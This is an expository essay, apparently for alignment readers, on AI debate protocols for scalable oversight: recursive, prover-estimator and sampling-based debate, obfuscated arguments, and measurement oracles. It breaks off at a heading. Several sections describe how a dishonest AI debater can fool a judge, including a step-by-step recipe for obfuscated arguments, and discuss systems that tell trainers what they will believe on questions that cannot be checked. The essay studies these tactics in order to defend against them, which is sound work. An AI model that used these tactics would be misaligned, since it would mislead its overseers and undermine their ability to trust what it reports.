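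Counterfactuals concern what would have happened had something been different. Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and the judge wants to know whether she would have recovered without it. A randomised trial can estimate how much the drug helps patients like her on average. It can't show what would have happened to her, because nobody can return her to the start of the illness and withhold the drug. Two worlds might match in every event that takes place and still differ on whether she would have recovered without the drug. Some philosophers conclude that there is no fact to know, in which case no AI knows it either.

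Other people have only indirect evidence of Alice's private thoughts. She can describe them, but she could use the same words if she were lying or had misremembered. Better brain imaging might one day let experiments reveal some thoughts, but it could not reveal a thought she had last year unless that thought had left some trace in her brain.

An AI system can know a fact in the last class. For example, a camera system might film the coin landing, store the word "heads" and delete the image. It would then know the result, and would have learned it by observation, as the cost argument requires. But the argument's third premise, that the judge can run the experiment again, is false here, because another toss would show only how the coin landed the second time.

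### Inaccessible information

Alignment researchers use a related notion, *inaccessible information*. It applies to things that an AI system has learned and that its developers would like it to report. A fact is accessible if the developers can reach it by one of two routes, or by combining them:

- **Direct checking.** The developers can test the system's claim against other accessible facts. Being able to do this even once during training may be enough.
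- **Transfer.** The simplest system that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers this one correctly. A system trained to predict events up to a day ahead may, for example, turn out to predict them a month ahead.

Some information is inaccessible because developers cannot check a system's reports of it. Suppose they train a system to predict what Alice will say next. Her thoughts help explain her words, so the system may build a detailed model of her thoughts. The developers can score its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing to score a description of her thoughts against, so the system may never learn to report what it has modeled.

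This distinction does not match the four classes above. A mathematical result that follows from what the developers already have may still be inaccessible if its proof is too long for them to check. A fact that no experiment could now recover, such as the result of the camera system's coin toss, might become accessible if the system's honesty on checkable questions transferred to questions that can't be checked.

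Critics of the second route object that the simplest system that does well on checkable questions might be one that works out which answer its trainers will reward. Such a system would give the true answer when the trainers can check it, and otherwise whatever answer they would find believable. Correct answers to checkable questions would then be no reason to trust the system on uncheckable ones.

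Defenders reply that the definition already excludes this, because a fact counts as accessible through transfer only if the system's answers are real evidence about it. A system that asserts that Neptune weighs 100 kilograms has not made Neptune's weight accessible. The critics answer that this requirement resolves the objection but makes the definition useless in practice, because developers cannot tell whether a system has transferred correctly.

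The two-worlds test supports the critics. In one world the system's answers reflect what it has learned, and in the other they match what its trainers want to hear. If its answers to all the checkable questions are the same in both, developers who see only the answers must reach the same conclusion about it in both. They need further evidence, such as a way to examine the system's internal workings or an independent reason to expect that honest answers will generalise. Honest answers may still generalise without such evidence, but the developers would have no grounds for relying on it.

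### A measurement as an oracle

Experiments can still reveal some facts that no computation can supply, but they take time. In the usual theory of oracles, every answer takes one step. Beggs, Costa and Tucker have developed a more realistic account, in which a Turing machine replaces the human experimenter, the physical equipment serves as its oracle, and the machine has to wait while the experiment runs.

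Their paper *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms* (2010) works through an idealised example, the collider. An object of unknown mass $\mu$, somewhere between 0 and 1 kilogram, sits at rest on a line. The machine chooses a test mass $m$ and fires it at the object at a speed $u$ of about one metre per second. If $m$ is smaller than $\mu$, the test mass bounces back. If $m$ is larger, it carries on forwards. One metre away on either side there is a flag, and the experiment ends when the test mass passes one of them. The conservation of momentum and energy gives its speed after the collision, and hence the waiting time:

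$$v_m=\frac{m-\mu}{m+\mu}\,u,\qquad t=\frac{1}{u}\cdot\frac{m+\mu}{|m-\mu|}.$$

The closer the test mass is to the unknown mass, the more slowly it moves after the collision.

To find $\mu$, the machine halves the range of possible values with each collision. It starts with a test mass of 0.5 kilograms. If that bounces back, $\mu$ lies between 0.5 and 1, so the next test mass is 0.75, and so on. Each collision yields one binary digit of $\mu$. If the true value is 0.7 kilograms, the first six collisions go as follows.

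| Test mass (kg) | Direction afterwards | Digit | Waiting time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | back | 1 | 6 |
| 0.75 | forwards | 0 | 29 |
| 0.625 | back | 1 | 18 |
| 0.6875 | back | 1 | 111 |
| 0.71875 | forwards | 0 | 76 |
| 0.703125 | forwards | 0 | 449 |

After about eleven and a half minutes, the machine has narrowed the mass to between 0.6875 and 0.7031 kilograms. A wait is sometimes shorter than the one before it, because the new test mass happens to be further from the true value. But at step $n$ the two masses differ by at most $2^{-n}$, so the wait is at least about $1.4\times 2^{n}$ seconds, a minimum that doubles with each digit. The twentieth digit takes at least 17 days and the thirtieth at least 47 years. Firing the test mass a thousand times faster would make every wait a thousand times shorter, but this would add only about ten digits in the same time.

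These figures apply when the machine can set each test mass exactly. If it can set the masses only to within some fixed error, it has to repeat the collisions and use statistics, and each further digit requires about four times as many repetitions.

### When to stop waiting

The machine does not have the value of $\mu$, so it cannot determine in advance how long a collision will take. If a test mass equals $\mu$, it stops and never reaches a flag. No procedure can establish in finite time that the two masses are equal, because the test mass might still be moving very slowly toward a flag. The machine therefore needs a timetable that limits how long it waits for each digit.

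Beggs and colleagues prove that for some masses, every timetable that a program can compute eventually fails. These masses have binary expansions with enormously long runs of 0s or 1s. Such a run means that the mass is extremely close to one of the test masses, so the collision takes extremely long. If the runs grow faster than any computable function, no computable timetable allows enough time for all of them.

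There are infinitely many such masses, but a mass chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being one of them. The theorem therefore has little practical force, but it does affect the argument about resources. Measuring any given number of digits takes a finite time unless the mass equals a possible test mass, so the premise that experiments need only finite resources still holds. But the amount needed can't always be calculated beforehand. Beggs and colleagues compare this to a research council that funds a group of scientists. Without a schedule, the council may go on paying for a result that is always due "eventually", but with one it may cut off the grant before the result arrives.

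The same paper uses a two-worlds argument to show that a program attached to the collider, though free to experiment, cannot decide whether the mass in front of it is unmeasurable. When the program stops, it has only narrowed the mass down to some interval, and every interval contains both measurable and unmeasurable masses. Every mass in that interval would have produced the same answers, so the program would have given the same verdict on each, and that verdict would be wrong for some. The test therefore also applies to a judge who can run experiments, except that $x$ now includes every answer the judge has received so far.

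### How much a measurement adds to a computer

In *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis*, Beggs, Costa and colleagues (2014) ask which yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can also take measurements of this kind. Their main example is a balance with the unknown mass on one pan. When the two masses are nearly equal, the pans move very slowly, so each further digit again takes longer. The waiting time doubles about every two digits, which is slower growth than in the collider but still exponential.

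The answer they reach is a class with an awkward name, BPP//log\*. The name breaks down as follows:

- **BPP** is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and has a limited chance of error.
- **The slashes** mean that the program also receives some *advice*. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, define this as an extra input that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The second slash means that the program has to be reliable only when the advice is correct.
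- **log** means that the length of the advice grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.
- **The star** means that the advice for questions of one length must also work for all shorter questions.

A computer that can measure an unknown quantity is about as powerful as an ordinary computer that can toss a coin and read a very short string of digits supplied in advance. The string grows by only a fixed number of digits each time the length of the question doubles.

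The hint in the theorem that *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* reports is logarithmic because of the waiting times. If $k$ digits take about $2^k$ steps, a machine limited to $n^c$ steps can obtain only about $c\log_2 n$ digits. For example, a machine allowed $n^2$ steps on a question of length $n$ has a million steps when the length is 1,000, enough for about 20 digits. When the length is 2,000, it has four million steps, enough for about 22.

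The strength of the limit depends on the assumptions. To prove that the balance gives a computer no more than this, Beggs and colleagues assume that the machine's timetable allows exponentially more time for longer queries. Without that assumption, the upper bound they report for experiments in which the test value can approach the unknown one from either side is much weaker and allows advice of polynomial length. *Classifying the computational power of stochastic physical oracles* proves that BPP//log\* is exactly the right class for every experiment with random outcomes that satisfies a stated list of axioms. The claim that no physical measurement could do better is a conjecture. It fits the cases that Beggs and colleagues have examined, including standard ways of measuring distance, electrical resistance and temperature. An earlier design of theirs is an exception because it takes the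 same time for every digit. In it, particles scatter off a wedge with a perfectly sharp point. Rounding off the point changed the results dramatically, which suggests that the exception depends on an object nobody could make.

Another result in the 2014 paper shows that the balance adds power only if some part of the equipment carries information the machine does not already have. Beggs and colleagues suppose that the "unknown" mass on the balance is exactly one half and that the machine computes its own time limits. The balance then adds nothing, and the machine solves exactly the problems in P. But if the time limits follow a function that no program can compute, the machine becomes more powerful again, because it can use the balance to get information about that function.

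Broersma and colleagues doubt that physical quantities could carry unlimited information. Theorists describe a mass by a real number with infinitely many digits, but that doesn't show that a physical mass has them. They point out that ecologists also describe the size of an animal population by a real number, although animals come in whole numbers. They also object that any advice must have a source, so uncomputable advice could never be written in the ordinary way. In reply to the first objection, Beggs and colleagues say that a Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, is no less an idealisation than a perfect balance.

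These objections count against using an experiment as a super-powerful computer, but they matter much less to a judge who wants to learn a fact. Measuring the mass on the balance helps if the judge does not know it and a few digits would settle the question. The mass does not need to encode anything uncomputable, and nobody has to have encoded anything in it.

The exponential growth in measurement time also applies only to the digits of a single quantity. When a judge needs many rough facts, the time grows in proportion to their number. Checking which way up a thousand coins are lying takes a thousand looks, whereas measuring one mass to its thousandth binary digit would take the collider something like $2^{1000}$ seconds.

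## When the human-checkable computation is too long to write out

A debate can require too much computation even when nobody needs to measure anything. In the pointing method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge reads only a few dozen bits, but Alice must first write out the whole computation in steps that a person could judge. If she reached her answer by a shortcut, the written-out version may be far longer than the computation she did.

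Suppose Alice has written a program with 1,000 functions and claims that it works. She can quickly tell whether a function is correct because she has learned from a lot of other code. A person could check a function too, but would need a million small steps. Alice's argument then consists of 1,000 quick answers, while the version a person could check has a billion steps.

### Two oracles and a cost function

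*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models such shortcuts with a second oracle, $\mathcal{D}$, alongside the human-judgment oracle, $\mathcal{O}$. The second oracle gives the answers that the debaters can reach with their own heuristics. Each oracle responds to a query $z$ with 0, 1 or $\bot$ ("I don't know"). Whenever $\mathcal{O}$ gives a definite answer, $\mathcal{D}$ gives the same one, but $\mathcal{D}$ also gives definite answers to some queries for which $\mathcal{O}$ returns $\bot$. "Is function 412 correct?" could be such a query.

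The model then makes an assumption about how the oracles are related. There is a program $P$ that can query $\mathcal{O}$ and that reproduces every answer of the stronger oracle:

$$P^{\mathcal{O}}(z)=\mathcal{D}(z)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

For a query of length $\ell$, the program takes at most $c(\ell)$ steps, and $c$ is called the cost function. In the example, $c$ is a million.

This assumption is the mathematical form of the argument that some finite number of human-checkable steps will replace whatever the machine knows. The extended Church-Turing thesis makes the assumption plausible for knowledge that comes from reasoning. The post does not claim that the assumption always holds, and concedes that $\mathcal{D}$ could be so much stronger than $\mathcal{O}$ that nothing useful is possible.

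It fails for world-dependent facts. Suppose the query is "Did the coin land heads?" and the debaters have seen the coin but the judge has not. $\mathcal{D}$ gives the right answer, but a person who has not seen the coin can only answer $\bot$, and all other human judgments are the same however the coin landed. By the two-worlds test, no program that queries only $\mathcal{O}$ can match $\mathcal{D}$ in both cases, so no cost function is large enough, however many judgments it allows.

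One could repair the assumption by letting $P$ query an environment oracle as well. One would then count both the judgments and the measurements needed for a machine answer, and extra judgments could not make up for a missing measurement. The repair would not help if only a camera had seen a coin before somebody picked it up.

### Expanding only the disputed answer

Where the assumption does hold, the debaters can try to avoid most of the billion steps. In a recursive debate, they expand only the part of the argument that they disagree about:

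1. Alice writes out her argument with the 1,000 machine answers, one for each function.
2. Bob points to one answer that he says is false.
3. Alice runs $P$ on that query alone and writes out its million human-checkable steps.
4. Bob points to one of those steps.
5. The judge checks that step, using at most one query to $\mathcal{O}$, and decides who was right about it.

Alice writes 1,001,000 steps instead of a billion. At a ten-thousandth of a cent per predicted judgment, this costs about $1 per question instead of $1,000. The difference matters in training, where a developer might need debates on a million questions.

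Adding levels to the debate saves more steps. If checking one function breaks down into 1,000 intermediate claims of 1,000 steps each, a three-level debate needs only 3,000 steps. In general, Alice writes about $dT$ steps in a debate with $d$ levels of $T$ steps, while the full version has $T^d$ steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a debate about code might go. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function on that input, and Bob objects to one step, a call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now has to find out which version is installed, and can ignore the rest of the program.

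### An error that neither debater can find

Recursive debate works only if Bob can identify which of Alice's answers is false. Suppose that one of the 1,000 functions contains an error, and that this time the code is so tangled that $\mathcal{D}$ returns "I don't know" for every function. Alice writes "correct" next to all 1,000 anyway. This is an obfuscated argument, in which Bob may be confident that code like this has a bug somewhere but cannot say which answer is false.

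If Bob picks an answer at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false one. He would need 693 debates, at about $1 each, to have an even chance of finding it, and he could be certain only after Alice had expanded all 1,000 answers, so nearly all of the saving is lost.

The judge cannot rely on Bob's claim that the program contains an error, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a flawless program. Checking individual steps may not reveal whether Bob is right, since almost every step is correct even in a program with one error. The judge is like someone who has not seen the coin, except that enough computation would show whether the program is flawless.

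A dishonest debater can produce such arguments deliberately and easily. Suppose Alice claims that a number $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two large secret primes. She divides the numbers between 1 and $N$ into 1,000 intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows $N$ is not prime, so they know that at least one interval contains a factor, and at most two do. But Bob would have to factor $N$ to say which, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do that quickly. Alice can make her argument even though she can't factor $N$ either.

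### Debates between people

The problem came up in practice before anyone had modeled it formally. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played both debaters and the judge. The questions included physics puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

Barnes and Christiano first dealt with some simpler forms of cheating. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant. They designed a rule that lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to the later part of the debate. If the copy and the debater explain the statement differently, the judge can see the inconsistency.

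They had no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, and found a general recipe for making them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would support your answer if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
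4. Argue for the sub-claim in the same way, and repeat.

The person following this recipe does not know which sub-claims are false, so an opponent has no hidden knowledge to draw out. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they studied.

Honest arguments did not look very different. In two honest examples, the debaters already had around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

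They concluded that most of the original theorem's strength depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. A conclusion is in MA if one party could simply hand over a written proof short enough for a polynomial-time program with random numbers to check.

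The evidence comes from a small group of people and a few puzzles, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would occur between AI systems. Barnes later wrote, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the recipe might well not work for arbitrary claims. Irving replied that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too weak to detect the problem. Developers therefore have little reason to assume that it has gone away. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that a safety argument based on debate would need.

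### Questions with a planted answer

One possible solution is to let Bob show that Alice could not know what she claims to know. In the factoring example, he can choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether some interval contains a factor of the product. If she says "no" about an interval that contains one, Bob reveals the factor and wins. If she says "I don't know", she admits that she cannot answer questions of this kind, which casts doubt on her 1,000 confident answers.

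*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls these planted questions trapdoor instances and gives two conditions for using them. Bob must be able to produce a question together with its answer, and Alice must be unable to distinguish the question from those that come up in real debates.

The first condition can fail. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that produces it. If the question is whether some input produces an output fixed in advance, Bob cannot plant an answer, because finding such an input is as hard for him as for Alice. But if the output may vary from question to question, he can choose the input first and compute the output from it. So whether the method works depends on details of the problem that have little to do with how hard it is.

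A commenter on the post also pointed out that Alice might say "I don't know" about the planted number even if she had known the factors of the original one. Her answer counts against her only if the two problems are equally hard for her. Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state that assumption in a useful form, and they turned to a different protocol.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, published in June 2025, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to show that his estimates are wrong. In the current version, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debate goes as follows:

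1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into $q$ sub-claims, under a fixed rule for how their truth determines the truth of the claim.
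3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the claim itself. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same amount.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
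6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the current claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's estimate was from that verdict.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor at each level, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In the earlier example of a program with one bug that nobody can locate, Bob says that exactly one of the 1,000 functions is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each function a 99.9% chance of being correct. This is consistent with his estimate that the program as a whole does not work, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 4. If she picks a function at random and says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average gain of zero. She could do better only if she knew something about where the bug is.

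The general theorem extends this to cleverer strategies. For any strategy that Alice uses, a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can produce estimates that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof builds these estimates by repeatedly finding a way Alice could profit from the current ones and adjusting them to remove it. The number of corrections has a limit that does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are.

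Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. The bound on his size contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, which is 1,536 for three sub-claims and about 10 billion for ten. A trained Bob might need much less than the bound allows, but the theorem gives no reason to expect he could handle 1,000 sub-claims at once in general.

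### Arguments that survive small errors

Now suppose that Alice is honest, all 1,000 functions are correct, and Bob makes the same estimates as before, this time dishonestly. Alice knows that 99.9% is too low for every function, but she gains only 0.001 whichever one she picks. With several levels like this, the difference between her rewards for honesty and for lying becomes too small for training to detect.

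The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let $M(z)$ be the conclusion that follows from them. Now replace $z$ with answers $z'$ that contain random errors, which may be related to one another in any way. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[z'_i\neq z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for each } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

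If each sub-claim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most $\rho$ times that limit.

An argument that needs all 1,000 functions to be correct has $\rho=1000$. If one randomly chosen answer is wrong, each answer has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong.

An argument from a majority of studies can be much more stable. Suppose Alice claims that most of 600 studies support a drug, and 400 do. To overturn the majority, 100 of the 400 would have to be unsound. Choosing those 100 at random keeps the chance of error in each study as low as possible, and gives each supporting study a one in four chance of being wrong, so $\rho=4$.

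Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with $d$ levels:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is $\rho$-stable, she can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, this is 1/256.
- **Soundness.** For any strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus an error that he can reduce by computing more. An Alice who is right half the time earns little more than 1/512.

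Soundness does not require stability, so a liar gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument. But an honest Alice also loses if her only argument is unstable. The protocol rejects some true conclusions to avoid accepting false ones.

The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error. In that version, Bob's estimate for each sub-claim could depend on whether the earlier ones were true, and the definition of stability limited the effect of errors in these conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim instead, as in the formula above. Three authors who joined the paper for that version found and fixed the error.

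The main dispute is about how many useful arguments are stable. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but said that the protocol did not solve the original examples from debates between people, because it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate. That includes every proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring mathematical proofs to be written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and reserving prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This division seems sensible, but nobody has yet shown that most questions fit clearly into one category or the other.

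The theorem also assumes that Bob can use the same heuristics as Alice. Irving noted in the same discussion that a much stronger or very different Alice might construct arguments that Bob could not defend against.

### Sampling the claims that matter

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob does not estimate anything. He works out how strongly the conclusion depends on each sub-claim and then picks one at random:

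1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the process for it.
4. At the last level, the judge decides whether Alice's answer is right.

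The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity, equals the $\rho$ in the definition of stability. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight over all sub-claims that this condition allows. In the drug example, he gives a weight of 1/100 to each of the 400 supporting studies. Overturning the majority requires reversing at least 100 of them, so every such set weighs at least 1, and the total is 4.

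If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all her answers is at most $\rho$. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he picks a false answer with probability at least $1/\rho$, even if he does not know which answers are false. After $d$ levels, the judge catches Alice with probability at least $1/\rho^{d}$.

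With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss in repeated debates justifies rejecting her answer. Catching a lie with 99% probability takes 293 debates. If every claim rests on 600 sub-claims, checking the whole tree would mean examining 216 million claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, their guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average over many questions. Second, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes.

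They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. If every claim in a tree of $d$ levels has sensitivity at least $\rho$, and the questions at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge together need at least

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^{d}$$

queries to reach the right verdict with an error probability of $\varepsilon$. For three levels of 1,000 steps in which every step matters, $\rho^d$ is a billion. A verdict that is 90% reliable would take at least 800 million queries, so recursion saves almost nothing. The failure of recursive debate on the program with one hidden bug was therefore not the fault of a badly chosen set of rules.

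The result leaves some room for progress. Bob might be able to use his own knowledge of the subject, which the proof leaves out. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have noticed a flaw. Theorists could also drop the black-box assumption, but Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgment, because a protocol would in effect have to read the code behind that judgment.

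### When the last step is a fact about the world

All these protocols help with gaps in reasoning. Recursive debate is enough when the debaters can locate an error that the judge could not have found. Prover-estimator debate and the sampling protocol also handle errors that the debaters cannot locate, if the argument has more evidence than it needs. None of these protocols gives the judge a fact that is missing from the oracle at the bottom of the tree.

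In the code review example, the debate depended on which version of a library was running on a production system. A judge can find that out only by looking it up. The two-oracle model would let a judge without access to the system answer "I don't know", but in the two later protocols the oracle must return 0 or 1 to every query. A judge who cannot look must name the version that seems more likely, and that guess counts as the correct answer in the theorems.

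*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests making computations more robust by rephrasing a question, or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces careless mistakes, but if none of the people can see the production system, asking more of them does not supply the missing information.

In the example of the 600 studies, the outcome of the debate depends on what the oracle reports. Suppose that 150 of the 400 supporting studies used fabricated data that no reader could detect. Only 250 studies really support the drug, so Alice's claim of a majority is false. If the oracle reports readers' judgments, every study that Bob picks passes, and Alice wins however many times they repeat the debate. If the oracle instead reports what the original patient records show, each pick has a 3 in 8 chance of exposing a fabricated study, and ten picks have about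 a 99% chance of exposing at least one.

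## What debate can certify when the judge can query the world

The formal model of debate in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) includes queries to the world, such as opening the patient records behind a study. Its oracle can return sensor readings and search results as well as human judgments, and none of the proofs depends on which of these it returns.

Debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater does little more work than it takes to answer the question and the judge does much less.

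### Checking one step of a transcript

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an input $x$ and a program $M$, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language. The program may query the oracle $\mathcal{O}$. Alice claims that the program ends with "yes", and Bob disputes this.

The debate then follows the pointing method, except that the disputed step may be a query to the world. Alice writes a transcript of every step, including each query and its reply, and Bob names one step he says is wrong. The judge repeats that step and, if it is a query, puts the same query to $\mathcal{O}$. Alice wins if her entry was right, and otherwise Bob wins.

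In the caffeine review, for instance, Bob might object that Alice copied one trial's exam results incorrectly. The judge looks up that trial and can ignore the other 499 studies.

If the program ends with "yes", Alice can write the true transcript, and every step Bob could name will pass. If the program ends with "no", any transcript that ends with "yes" must contain a step that does not follow from the entries before it. Bob can find such a step by running the program himself and finding the first place where his results differ from Alice's.

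Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the program takes $T$ steps and each query is $\ell$ bits long, the honest debater's work grows like $T\log T$, the judge's work grows like $\ell\log T$, and the judge makes at most one query, however large $T$ is. This depends on an opponent who can find the false step, because otherwise the judge would not know where to look.

Alice can also design the procedure herself. For example, a researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then writes a research plan and justifies each part of it, and the agreed program is to check her justification and carry out the plan. The theorem still holds, but its count of the debaters' work starts only once they have the plan. If Alice needed a thousand failed pilot experiments to come up with the plan, those experiments are not counted.

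### A verdict relative to the oracle

Theorists write $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)$ for the output of program $M$ on input $x$ when the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ answers its queries. The debate certifies this output, so the verdict may be false if the oracle answers incorrectly.

Suppose the program queries a thermometer to determine whether a room is above 20 °C. The room is at 19 °C, but the thermometer reads two degrees high, so $M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)$ is "yes". Alice wins by saying "yes". Bob loses even if he knows the real temperature and can explain what is wrong with the thermometer, because the judge repeats the query and gets the same reply Alice did. In this theorem, honesty means reporting the oracle's replies faithfully, even when they are wrong about the room.

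The agreed program could consult a second thermometer, but then the verdict would depend on both instruments. The verdict also depends on the program. If the plan for the caffeine review leaves out unpublished trials, the debate certifies the result of an incomplete review.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle answered some queries incorrectly. Later protocols avoid part of the problem by covering only some conclusions. Chen and colleagues, for example, study computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change.

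### The parity of a million sensor readings

Suppose a million sensors each show a fixed reading of 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Computer scientists call this the parity of the readings. Changing any one reading changes the answer, so by the two-worlds test, no computation can reliably find the parity from only 999,999 of them. A judge working alone has to read every sensor, which takes almost two years at one minute each.

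Now let Alice and Bob debate it by halving. Alice claims that the number of 1s is odd, when it is actually even.

1. Alice states the parity of the first 500,000 readings and of the last 500,000. To match her claim, she must say that one is odd and the other even.
2. The true parities are either both odd or both even, so exactly one of her statements is false. Bob points to that half.
3. Alice splits it in the same way, and they continue.

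After at most 20 rounds they are down to one sensor, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. Alice says, for example, that sensor 412,007 shows 1. The judge reads it and finds 0. If Alice's original claim had been true, she could have given the true parity every time, and the last reading would have matched her answer.

The judge has taken one reading instead of a million, but the debaters still need all of them. Bob can tell which half has the false claim only if he knows that half's parity, which takes all of its readings. Alice needs the readings too if she is to answer honestly. Debate therefore saves the judge from repeating the experiments, but somebody must still read all million sensors before it starts. Alice and Bob can share the results if both trust the record.

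Bob can still check Alice's claim if he lacks one reading. He checks each half he knows in full and, if he finds no error there, follows the half with the gap until the judge reads the missing sensor. If he lacks 1,000 readings, both halves may contain gaps, and he has to guess. By choosing each half with probability proportional to its number of gaps, he has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false reading. Alice can keep his chance to exactly 1 in 1,000 if she knows where his gaps are.

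The lower bound that Li and colleagues proved for human judgments applies here too. Each of the million readings can change the answer, so unless Bob already knows them, he and the judge need at least 800,000 readings between them to reach a 90% reliable verdict.

Parity is an extreme case because every reading matters. A clear majority is much easier to check, as in the example of the 600 studies. If two thirds of the million sensors showed 1, a judge could read 100 of them at random and find the majority value with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, without help from either debater.

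### How many bits the judge must inspect

The judge also has to read some of what the debaters write. In their 2026 paper on the judge's time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every bit the judge inspects, whether it comes from Alice, Bob or the input. They call the smallest number of bits that suffices for a question its *debate query complexity*. The pointing method again needs about 23 bits for the parity of a million readings, with Alice writing out the parity of larger and larger groups of sensors.

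The judge can do only slightly better than this. Each bit that the judge reads is 0 or 1, so it can lead to at most two different places to look next. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits therefore has at most $2^{\ell}-1$ places to look, counting every possible course of the debate. All million readings must be among those places. If one were not, changing it would change the right answer but could not change the verdict. This requires

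$$2^{\ell}-1\ge 1{,}000{,}000,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell\ge 20.$$

A judge who chooses at random where to look saves at most about three bits, even if allowed to be wrong a third of the time. The proof resembles the argument about the hidden coin. If two sets of readings differ at only one sensor, Alice can argue as she honestly would if the first set were real, and Bob as he honestly would if the second were. The judge then sees the same exchange whichever set is real, and can tell which debater is lying only by reading that sensor.

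Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a logarithmic bound for every question that debate can efficiently decide, and this bound has a converse. If the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ for a question, debate can efficiently decide it, provided that the judge also receives advice of polynomial length. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open problem whether so few bits would be enough for the judge if the debaters were more limited.

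This way of counting treats every bit equally, which makes sense if the judge is reading a file. If the input comes from experiments, the judge can read a bit of Bob's pointer at a glance but may need a day in the laboratory to get a bit of input. Fortunately, at most two of the 23 bits in the parity debate come from sensors.

### Noisy experiments

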